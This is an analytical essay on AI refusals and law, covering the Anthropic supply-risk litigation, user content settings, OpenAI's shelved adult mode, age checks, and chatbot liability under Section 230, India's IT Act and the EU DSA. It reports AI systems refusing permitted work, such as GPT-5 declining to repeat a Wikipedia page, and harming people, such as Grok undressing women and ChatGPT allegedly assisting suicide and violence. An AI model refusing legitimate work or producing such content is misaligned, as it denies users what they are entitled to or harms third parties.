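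Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that a supplier will sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it in order to spy on or disrupt its use. The majority took "manipulate" to mean controlling something for any motive, as one turns a doorknob. Henderson thought that, in a list of hostile acts, the word had to mean deliberate subversion. Her reading is more natural. Under the majority's reading, any supplier that limits what its product does could be a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain where they stand.

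On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law stands, despite Lin's ruling against the other designation.

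### Whose morality binds whom

The government's argument deserves consideration apart from how it treated Anthropic. It is that nobody elected Amodei, and that if Congress has left a military use lawful, and a President and a Secretary who answer to the voters want it, a supplier's private morality should not stand in the way. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Katsas, more soberly, weighed the danger of a model that shuts down during an operation against the danger of one that picks the wrong target, and held that in a republic the President and the Secretary should decide how to balance them.

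Supporters of the government add that an army cannot plan around a tool whose permitted uses might change with its maker's opinions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. At the appeal hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

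This is a very good reason not to buy Claude, but a much poorer reason to bar a company that makes both missiles and refrigerators from using Claude for the refrigerators. Anthropic's lawyer told the court that a government that distrusted the model could decline to do business with the company, and Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. A vendor that turns down a contract does not govern the buyer. It would come closer to doing so if no other company could provide a comparable model, but Hegseth himself had said plenty could.

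### What the case leaves open

The restrictions that Anthropic would not give up were promises in a contract, though the dispute is often described as one about what Claude will refuse. The district court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. If a general had broken the promise and used Claude Gov to track Americans, the contract would not have stopped the model from helping. A model trained to refuse a request, by contrast, declines it regardless of what the customer has signed. Anthropic could have accepted "all lawful uses" and still delivered a model that refused some lawful orders.

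The courts therefore did not decide whether a government may make a developer retrain a model to refuse less. That question would have arisen if Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. They also did not decide whether a model's refusals are protected expression. The speech at issue was Anthropic's and Amodei's public statements about AI, so the argument from *Moody* remains untested here. Both courts left the Pentagon free to buy from another company.

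Still, the ruling in Washington gives developers that want government contracts a reason to train their models to refuse less, because the majority counted Claude's built-in restrictions as part of the risk. Anthropic warns in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

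### Objections from the user's side

Most users can choose among several suppliers, as the Pentagon could, but less easily than the argument from competition suggests. A few companies make the best models, and they may all decline the same request because they fear the same bad publicity. Pupils have to use whichever chatbot their school has bought. After a soft refusal, users may not know to look elsewhere.

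Some philosophers think that this much power brings duties. Matthew Kramer, whom Brown quotes, argues that companies running social networks control a public forum and must therefore respect freedom of expression there. The argument is weaker for a chatbot, where one person questions a machine and nobody is trying to reach an audience. Where a few companies dominate, governments could use antitrust measures against them. Brown suggests this for social networks partly because antitrust measures do not let the state choose what people see, and the same would be true for AI.

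Developers' published rules are also often too vague for a user to predict a refusal. Brown cites a 2024 study by Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, which found that company policies on AI content went "significantly beyond the legitimate interests that justify speech restrictions" and might be biased on subjects such as transgender athletes. Developers can argue, perhaps rightly, that a vague rule lets the model consider context and that a precise one would produce sillier refusals. But courts also apply vague rules, and they publish their decisions so that people can learn what the rules mean. Developers could likewise publish their decisions on a sample of difficult requests.

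A developer also has its own reputation to protect. A dangerous answer can become a news story, while a student who gets a needless refusal just closes the window. This should make companies too cautious, though how often models over-refuse has to be measured. Commercial interest can also make companies too permissive, and their ability to act before harm occurs helps little if they don't use it. X could have stopped Grok from undressing women in photographs before anyone complained, but did so only after two weeks of public outrage and official threats.

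The lack of an appeal is the hardest objection to answer, as a minor episode in the Anthropic case illustrates. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic learned of this and worked with the agency and outside partners to allow the uses the agency needed. A student who gets the same refusal can rephrase the question or try another chatbot, but has nobody at the company to persuade. Developers could offer ordinary users a complaints procedure like the one the EU requires of social networks, or let them adjust more of the settings. The developer would still make the decision in either case, but a complaints procedure would cost money, and no competitor is forcing developers to provide one.

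## The case for letting users choose

People who want users to decide what a model refuses think adults should set the limits on answers that are legal and mainly affect the person asking. They start from cases like an adult asking ChatGPT for an explicit love story about two invented characters. If the story is disgusting, nobody else has to read it.

Letting users choose respects their autonomy. Adults may take risks with their own lives, and they usually know their purposes better than a company does. A novelist writing a drunken scene and a recovering alcoholic may want opposite things from the same model, and no single rule suits both. OpenAI partly accepts this argument. Its Model Spec of October 2025 aims to "maximize users' autonomy" where that is safe and feasible.

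In Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought*, policy consultant Caroline De Cock compares a private exchange with a chatbot to writing in a notebook. She argues that restricting it therefore interferes with thought as well as speech, though she would keep stricter rules for public posts. The comparison works well for stories and opinions but badly for instructions, because a chatbot, unlike a notebook, can teach its user to make a poison.

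### The right to hear

Users' legal argument has to rest on a right to receive information, because a refusal does not stop them from saying anything. Brown traces one version of this argument to *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the US government had denied a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom a university had invited to speak. The Supreme Court ruled for the government but acknowledged that the denial affected the First Amendment rights of the Americans who wanted to hear him. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein infers that a restriction on speech needs a justification if listeners object, even when the speaker has no rights of its own, as is presumably true of a chatbot. In Europe, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information "without interference by public authority".

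Since these rights bind only governments, supporters of user choice must either persuade developers to offer settings or persuade legislatures to require them.

The right to information can also support regulation. Brown discusses the philosopher Marciel, who bases the right on citizens' need to be well informed and to have well-informed fellow citizens. The second need complicates the case for user choice, because a voter who sets a chatbot to confirm his opinions affects everybody who has to live under the government he helps elect. Marciel accepts that his argument might justify requiring private media to present different views fairly, and Brown recognizes that a government could use it to justify similar rules for chatbots.

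### Settings in ChatGPT and Copilot

As of late 2026, ChatGPT has a "Reduce sensitive content" switch. According to OpenAI's help page *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, it makes the model more cautious about content such as gore, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay and unhealthy dieting. Adults can turn it on or off unless a school or employer controls the setting. Turning it off only restores ChatGPT's ordinary behaviour, so adults can use it to get more refusals than OpenAI's standard, but not fewer.

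In Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a workplace assistant, an employee can turn off the filter for harmful content for one conversation. Microsoft intends this option for people such as police investigators, lawyers and social workers, who may need to discuss violence or abuse in detail. The option affects only text, and nobody can turn off the protections for biosecurity, copyright and images.

This design is sensible because it loosens the rules for people with a reason and keeps the protections whose failure could hurt outsiders. But the employee chooses only after Microsoft has decided which protections are optional and the employer has decided who gets the switch.

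### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI came close to offering the public a looser setting. Early in 2025 it was planning a "grown-up mode", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode*. That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025).

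The company planned to launch the mode in December 2025, postponed it to early 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*, gives several reasons. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were hard to filter out. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot. Some investors did not see why OpenAI should risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

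The age check was also unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that it mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults, and puts the number of underage users at 100 million a week. At that rate, about 12 million minors could have gained access.

ChatGPT's adult-content mode still had no launch date on 6 September 2026, and the old restrictions still applied to people who asked for erotica, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

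The worry about minors is a strong reason to delay. The investors' worry is about the company, and adults who wanted a story had no say in how OpenAI weighed it. Other companies were selling sexual chatbots long before Altman's announcement (O'Brien, 2025, *Dating chatbot expert*), so these adults can go elsewhere. But many of those companies are small and get less scrutiny, so OpenAI's caution may send the users its advisers worried about to less careful firms.

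### Other suppliers

Switching to another company's model can help users because the models differ. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues put 64 lawful but controversial requests to each of eight models, and combined the results with scores for the companies' policies and openness. xAI's Grok 4 ranked highest for "free-speech culture" and the Chinese models from Alibaba and DeepSeek ranked lowest, though none was excellent. But people choose a model for many reasons, such as how well it writes code, and they have to accept its refusals too.

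When a business deploys a model, it makes choices on its users' behalf. Microsoft lets business customers decide how severe content must be before a filter blocks it, though they need Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off, according to *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. Singapore's government offers public services its own filter, which catches unsafe text in local slang that gets past both the model's training and OpenAI's moderation filter, according to *LionGuard 2* (2025). The people who use those services do not choose the filter, so this is user choice only if the organisation deploying the model counts as the user.

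Open-weight models give individuals the most control. Someone who downloads one can change its instructions, leave out the filters and, with some skill, retrain it to refuse less. The original developer cannot see that person's requests. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024), a study of automated moderators, used small open models partly because they can run on a local server without sending anyone's text elsewhere.

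The developer still decides how an open-weight model behaves when released, which matters to anyone who cannot retrain it. Three of the eight models that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested were open-weight, including the two Chinese models that ranked lowest. A developer that later discovers a dangerous ability in such a model cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

### Could outside filters do the job?

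An older proposal would give users of social networks more control without relying on the networks' good judgment. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues want users to be able to choose "middleware", an outside service that ranks, labels or hides posts by its own rules. Keller (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, imagines a version of Facebook that Disney has made suitable for children, or Google News with fact-checks from a trusted newspaper. Critics replied that middleware would not reduce toxic content and might increase it. In *The Future of Big Tech*, the Stanford group answered that neither governments nor companies may legitimately use their power to suppress such content.

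Keller supports the idea but lists four unsolved problems: outsiders would have to process huge amounts of data, somebody would have to pay them, judging content is expensive, and a user's feed contains friends' private posts. In an earlier attempt in the early 2000s, the Internet Content Rating Association planned to let people filter the web with lists from groups they trusted, such as a block-list from a church. The groups never produced the lists because the work was hard and nobody paid for it.

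Bluesky, a social network with over 45 million users, has had more success since it began letting people build and share their own feeds in 2023. There are now more than 100,000 such feeds. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, interviewed 24 people who make them and two who build the tools. They found that the system depends on unpaid hobbyists, who pay for their own servers and lack much of Bluesky's data on how people use the feeds.

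Some of the problems Keller raises would be smaller for chatbots. A conversation with a model contains no friends' posts, though the filter company would see what the user wrote unless the filter ran on the user's machine. Judging content is also getting cheaper. In *PAM*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) turned written policies into labelled examples and trained filters on them without human labellers. The filters did better than strong general-purpose safety filters in tests on age limits, dietary rules, cultural norms and limits on medical advice. A religious school could perhaps write a page of rules and have a working filter soon afterwards.

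But middleware that filters a model's answers can only remove content. On social media, middleware can show users posts that Facebook ranks low, because those posts already exist. When GPT-5 refuses to repeat "History of abortion", it produces no answer for a filter to let through. Middleware would therefore help a parent who wants a stricter model but not a historian who wants a looser one. To help the historian, developers would have to offer outsiders a model with fewer trained refusals and let them add their own. Columbia News' *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control* reports that social media middleware also depends on platforms, which must be willing, or legally required, to open their systems.

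### Explicit fiction and pictures of real people

The love story is a good case for user choice because the adult who turns on explicit fiction is the one who reads it, and can turn it off again. The characters are invented, so the story doesn't embarrass a real person. A developer may still decline to provide erotica, as a publisher may, but it would be hard to justify that refusal as protecting anyone.

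If the same adult asks for a realistic nude picture of a colleague, a setting can record only the user's consent, but the person exposed is the colleague, who knows nothing about the setting. eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules* reports that xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine, had a "Spicy" mode that users could select, and that it produced sexualised deepfakes of celebrities. Grok also undressed women in images on X without their consent.

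A picture differs from a private fantasy, even if nobody else has seen it, because it can be copied and sent in seconds. The colleague cannot protect herself from a file she has never heard of, and a developer cannot tell which users will keep the picture to themselves. An explicit story about her falls somewhere between a fantasy and a picture. Readers would know it was made up, but it could still humiliate her if it got around the office.

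Whether users should be able to switch off a refusal depends less on how offensive the answer is than on who would bear the harm. No user should be able to switch off refusals about pathogens, because the people who would catch the disease have not agreed to the risk.

### Children, people in crisis and unused settings

Most supporters of user choice make an exception for children. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens for users aged 13 to 17, with limits on content about suicide and self-harm and on sexual or romantic chats (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*). Teenagers cannot turn off "Reduce sensitive content", but a parent with a linked account may be able to. In October, the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the product and found that its guardrails did not work as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT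 for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Looser rules for adults are harder to defend while the protection for teenagers is unreliable.

Adults in crisis are a harder problem, because the argument from autonomy assumes that people's choices reflect what they want for themselves. Someone who turns off cautious answers about self-harm while feeling well may need them later in a crisis. One of OpenAI's advisers warned that an erotic ChatGPT could become a "sexy suicide coach", and the company already faces lawsuits over users' deaths. Supporters of choice could agree that users shouldn't be able to change how a model handles suicide. That seems right, but it means the developer must watch for signs of distress in every conversation, including those of adults who don't want to be monitored.

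Many people will also never open the settings. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that many social media users do not know what they can adjust, and they point out that people who want entertainment have little patience for configuring a feed. If chatbot users are similar, whoever picks the default decides for most of them. Users who get an open refusal at least learn there is something to change, and a developer could link to the setting in the refusal itself.

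### The privacy cost of age checks

OpenAI separates adults from children by estimating each user's age from signals such as the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed, according to its *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. OpenAI said in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that it applies the stricter rules when it is unsure. An adult mistaken for a teenager can send a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and passes on only the user's date of birth or other age information.

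Adults who don't want OpenAI to guess their age from their behaviour can, where the check is available, avoid this by verifying it with Persona. They can therefore let one company profile them or show their face or ID to another. For somebody who wants to ask about a sexual problem without anyone knowing, neither is attractive. An adult whom the system has misjudged can usually skip the check and keep using ChatGPT under the teenage rules, but in some places, such as Italy, the law requires a check, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*

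Nobody checks the age of a person who runs an open-weight model on a laptop. This avoids the privacy problem that age checks create for adults, but it also gives a fourteen-year-old the same access.

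## Whether a model's answer counts as the developer's own speech

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died after months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide, sued OpenAI. The company blamed his "misuse" of the service and argued that Section 230, a US law, barred the family's claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. But that law protects online services from liability for what other people write, and ChatGPT wrote the replies. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate hearing that he did not think Section 230 was "even the right framework" for the company's product, according to Semafor.

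If a model's answers are the developer's own speech, anyone they harm can sue the developer much as they could sue a newspaper. Courts would then influence what models refuse by applying the ordinary law of defamation and negligence. The developer would also have a stronger claim to the freedom newspapers have to choose what they print.

Developers would like both that freedom and the safe harbour. American social networks have largely had both, because users write the posts and the networks only arrange them. Yet even their position has become less secure. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned that if a network's recommendations are its own expression, as *Moody* suggests, Section 230 does not protect them. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, count this among the rulings that have gradually weakened the law. A developer that claimed free speech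 rights in text its model had composed would be more exposed to the same reasoning than a social network is.

Authorship also matters to the case for official direction. India's IT ministry threatened to remove X's safe harbour over Grok's pictures, but that threat means little if the safe harbour never covered them. If the person who writes a prompt counted as the author, the case for user choice would be stronger, because the people who choose an answer would also be responsible for it. xAI has gone to court on a similar theory. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the company had sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Other plaintiffs were suing xAI on the opposite theory at the time.

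### United States: who "provided" the answer

Section 230 applies only to information "provided by another information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. The words "in part" make it harder for developers to claim this protection, because the company's model generates the wording of the answer, even though a user supplies the question and millions of other people wrote the training text.

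Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* contrasts this with a traditional search engine, which shows links to and excerpts from pages that others published. It predicts that developers will reply that a model only "remixes" its training data, and argues that this defense should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false statement did not exist anywhere before. That seems right, because if a chatbot invents a criminal conviction, nobody else provided that information.

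A developer has a stronger claim to Section 230 protection when the model adds little. For example, GPT-5 refused to repeat Wikipedia's "History of abortion" page. If it had complied, OpenAI could plausibly have claimed that protection, because Wikipedia's editors wrote every word. Summarizing a document that the user uploads falls somewhere between repeating a text and writing a new one. The law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Reason, suggests that courts may end up treating model and user as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent.

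Most of the rulings so far concern social networks that use generative AI, and Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts* describes them as divided. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that X did not lose its Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. In March 2026 the same court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in *Bouck v. Meta* because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Victims of a scam in Chinese penny stocks had responded to the advertisements, one of which appeared to show the television investor Kevin O'Leary promoting a group for stock tips. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, thinks the ruling should worry many company boards.

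Whether Meta's defence succeeds depends heavily on what the plaintiffs complain about. In a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, which concerned the same kind of advertisement, they focused on how Facebook's algorithms had spread it, and the defence succeeded. Goldman (2026) adds in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the *Bouck* plaintiffs lost even though Meta had no safe harbour, because the court later held that federal securities law displaced their claims.

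These rulings suggest that a company keeps its protection when its AI sorts or deletes other people's words and may lose it when the AI adds words. Developers are probably in a weaker position than Meta was in *Bouck*, because a scammer had written the first draft in that case, while a chatbot usually replies without a draft from someone else.

### Garcia and the ChatGPT suits

People often cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies* for more than it decided. Megan Garcia alleges that Character.AI chatbots emotionally and sexually abused her son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself in February 2024 at age 14. The defendants, who include Google, asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, mainly on First Amendment grounds, according to Futurism. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused. She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", the Daily Journal reports, and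 she faulted the defendants for not explaining why words that a language model strings together should count as speech.

Conway rejected the defence "at least for now", in the words of The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025). She did not hold that chatbot output can never be speech, and Semafor notes that she did not directly address Section 230.

A firm ruling that chatbot output is not speech would weaken users' right to hear. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* also reports a warning that a government could then forbid chatbots to acknowledge more than two genders. Courts can avoid such a ruling without giving developers immunity, because American law already protects newspaper articles as speech and still lets people sue over defamatory ones.

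A Delaware judge took roughly that course in *Starbuck v. Google*. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck says that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams let his suit proceed, holding that ordinary defamation precedents governed the early stages of the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She also declined to dismiss Starbuck's theory that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, although his source was the chatbot itself. A jury should want better evidence, because models explain their own refusals poorly.

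The suits over harm to ChatGPT users have so far focused on questions other than whether its answers are OpenAI's own speech. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case about a man who killed his mother and himself. At that point the parties were disputing how far the case overlapped with others in state courts (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). A widow whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has also told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

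On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, as Florida had done in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the main charge is that OpenAI told people, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions, and that some of its guardrails are easy to get round. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

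The states have largely avoided the question of who wrote a model's answers. OpenAI undoubtedly wrote its own assurances of safety, so a court can decide whether they were deceptive without deciding who wrote ChatGPT's replies. The FTC's proposal also relies on deception law, so a developer could face deception claims both because its model refused too little and because it left too much out without saying so.

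### India: a safe harbour for Grok?

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects an intermediary from liability for information that third parties supply, if the intermediary does not initiate the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify its contents. Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images* cites two Delhi High Court decisions, from 2016 and 2018, that distinguish passive intermediaries from active ones, which may lose the protection.

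Grok's training, settings and filters determined what the picture of the undressed woman looked like, and Grok's own account posted it. That makes it hard to call X's role passive, even though X could say that a user supplied both the original photograph and the instruction to undress her.

No Indian court has ruled on whether a model's answer counts as the developer's own speech. The ministry dealt with X by letter. Supreme Court Observer suggests that this suited the government, because a judgment about Grok would have set a precedent for every other generative tool. X keeps its immunity for now.

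Chatbots outside social networks may not be intermediaries. Deshpande and Anam (2026), in *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India’s Response to the Grok Debacle*, point out that the ministry could act against Grok only through X's duties as a social network. They say a stand-alone chatbot that made the same pictures might have fallen into a "regulatory grey zone". The company would have had no safe harbour to lose, and officials would have had no clear power to require safeguards or testing in advance. Prosecutors could still have used the criminal law, but only after the pictures existed.

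The amended IT Rules that took effect on 20 February 2026 fill part of this gap. An intermediary that offers a tool for making realistic synthetic audio, pictures or video must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making unlawful material with it, which in practice is a duty to refuse. It must also label the rest. The rules do not cover plain text, which is most of what a chatbot writes. They also depend on the company behind the tool being an intermediary, which is in doubt under Section 79, and a ministry cannot widen an Act of Parliament by making rules under it.

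### European Union: a search engine, in part

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the Act's risk duties for the largest services.

The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites". ChatGPT can do this, and its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million. But many ChatGPT conversations don't use web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say it is still undecided whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They see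 an argument that it is already covered, because OpenAI must assess the risks of "related systems" as well as of search itself.

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, suggests, for example, that a user who asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election is probably using the regulated service, while one who discusses whom to vote for may not be.

Stan also argues that the alternative label, "very large online platform", would have implied that a model's output is other people's material, and so would have provided a safe harbour from liability. The Commission has not given this as its reason. The two labels also differ less than this argument suggests, because the Act treats search engines as intermediaries too and does not say which of its liability rules, if any, covers them.

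The safe harbour for hosts in Article 6 applies to information that a user provides. That describes a file somebody uploads to ChatGPT but not ChatGPT's reply. OpenAI is therefore partly a search engine and partly a host, but it is probably neither for the text its model composes. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026) considers the designation defensible but notes that legislators built the Act for services that spread other people's content, whereas chatbots also create their own. Liability for a false answer would then depend mostly on national law. In *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all*, Marcus mentions a German decision that holds companies liable for their chatbots' errors.

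The designation does little to help a student whose question ChatGPT refuses to answer. The duty to give reasons (Article 17) applies to hosts, and the complaint procedure and outside dispute bodies (Articles 20 and 21) apply to platforms. All three concern what users post. Her best hope is indirect help from the Commission, which could ask how often ChatGPT's search refuses lawful questions, because freedom of information is among the fundamental rights that OpenAI must consider when it assesses risks. Outside researchers will be able to request data to check the answer.

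### How refusing differs from removing

If Facebook deletes a user's insult to an Austrian politician, people may already have read it, whereas ChatGPT can refuse to write a similar insult before it exists. The refusal completely prevents the harm if the insult would have been illegal, but nobody can be certain that it would have been. American courts are especially suspicious of government orders that stop speech in advance, and a statute that requires models to refuse works in much the same way.

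When Facebook deletes a post, it must find the author and explain why. ChatGPT has no author to notify and can explain a refusal in one sentence to the user, who is already waiting for a reply. A soft refusal is therefore harder to excuse than a social network's failure to notify an author.

If Facebook removes a comment by mistake, it can restore it, as YouTube did with Stephanie Lenz's video. When OpenAI's model refuses a request, there is no answer to restore or to show a judge, so a reviewer would do better to look at refusal rates.

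The deletion also affects a single comment, whereas a refusal that OpenAI has trained into its model affects everyone who asks for something similar, including customers of the schools and law firms that build products on it. Those businesses generally cannot train the refusal out. However, a refusal deletes nothing, and the article "History of abortion" stayed on Wikipedia throughout.

### What carries over from safe harbours

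The Indian and American courts in *Shreya Singhal* and *Zeran* worried about making a company judge every complaint at its own risk. The same worry applies to chatbots, because a politician who dislikes an answer should not be able to make the developer liable for the next one just by objecting. But a complaint about a model can reveal a fault that will recur, which a complaint about a single post usually does not. A sensible rule would require the developer to check whether the answer can be reproduced and, if it is plainly illegal, to fix the model within a reasonable time. The Digital Services Act's test for complaints to hosts could define "plainly illegal".

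Giving reasons and allowing appeals also carry over, with some changes. A model can label a refusal as one and cite the rule behind it, provided that somebody checks that the cited rule is the real one. Because there is no removed item to restore, a successful appeal would correct the model or the filter, and the American counter-notice has no equivalent.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse for a developer than for a company that hosts other people's posts. AOL did not write the advertisements that led to Kenneth Zeran's harassment, and it could not have read every post beforehand. OpenAI cannot read every answer beforehand either, but it trains and tests the model that writes them, so a court can fairly ask what it did about answers it should have foreseen. OpenAI has a stronger claim to ignorance of a user's plans, which it pleads in the Florida State case.

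### What would settle the question

In the United States, settling the question will take an appeal in a case where the developer has pleaded Section 230 and the model composed the harmful text itself. *Raine* could become that case, but it may take years. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds courts increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI when companies seek early dismissal. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in a social media case that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not protect companies from being sued. Developers that lose an early motion to dismiss in those states' federal courts will therefore probably have to wait until the end of the case to appeal.

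Congress could act sooner but shows little sign of it. Senators of both parties have introduced a bill to end Section 230, but Marcus cites an estimate that it has a 1 per cent chance of passing. The bill would also remove social networks' protection for users' posts, a much larger change. The legal scholar Jess Miers, also quoted in Reason, expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity, designed for its "mixed authorship". A narrower statute could treat text a model composes as the developer's for liability purposes, exclude text it copies or retrieves from someone else, and set how much care the developer must take over the text the model composes.

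In India, Parliament could amend Section 79, or the Supreme Court could decide whether a company that generates a picture has "modified" what the user supplied. In the European Union, a national court could ask the Court of Justice whether a model's reply is ever information that a user provides. These steps would deal only with answers that a model gave and would not let a user complain about a refusal.

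## Whether liability makes online services remove too much

The judges in *Shreya Singhal* and *Zeran* expected companies liable for their users' posts to delete lawful ones to be safe. If they were right, making developers liable for harmful answers should also lead to needless refusals. Simple arithmetic supports the judges, but the evidence from social networks and search engines is mixed.

### The arithmetic

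Suppose that keeping a post is worth *v* to a service, in advertising or in the goodwill of the user who wrote it. If the service keeps a post that turns out to be unlawful, it pays *L* in damages, fines and legal costs. Call the chance that the post is unlawful *p*. Keeping the post then earns *v* and costs *pL* on average, while removing it earns nothing and costs nothing. A service that cares only about money removes the post whenever *pL* is greater than *v*, which is the same as saying

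*p* > *v*/*L*.

Suppose a service earns $1 (*v*) from each post it keeps and pays $1,000 (*L*) for each of those that is unlawful. It will remove any post with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being unlawful. If it receives complaints about 1,000 posts, of which 5 per cent are sound, and cannot tell which ones, it must treat every post as having a 5 per cent chance of being unlawful. It therefore removes all 1,000, including 950 lawful posts. Keeping them all would have earned it $1,000 and cost it $50,000.

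The service could pay a lawyer to read each post. Even a lawyer who never made a mistake would save only the 950 lawful posts, worth $950 to the service, so the service would pay at most 95 cents per complaint, which is enough for very little legal advice. Tight deadlines and vague laws make good advice harder to get, and Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, blames both for the removal of lawful speech in Europe.

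The basic problem is that *v* measures only what the post is worth to the service. The post may be worth far more to its author and readers, but the service does not bear their loss when it removes the post.

Under a court-order rule, the service is not liable for ignoring a complaint, so it can keep all 1,000 posts and remove one only when a judge orders it to. If the judges make no mistakes, all 950 lawful posts stay up, but so do the 50 unlawful ones until somebody goes to court, which many victims cannot afford. Chile makes a service liable only if it knowingly disobeys a court order that names the content, according to Joshi's *Indian Intermediary Liability Regime*. For copyright, Canada has the service pass the complaint on to the user. Where an official's notice counts as much as a court order, as in India, the number of lawful posts removed depends on how careful the officials are.

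Immunity reduces *L* to zero. The service then keeps every post that is worth anything to it, including the 50 unlawful ones. It still deletes posts with a negative *v*, many of them lawful, because they drive away advertisers or other users.

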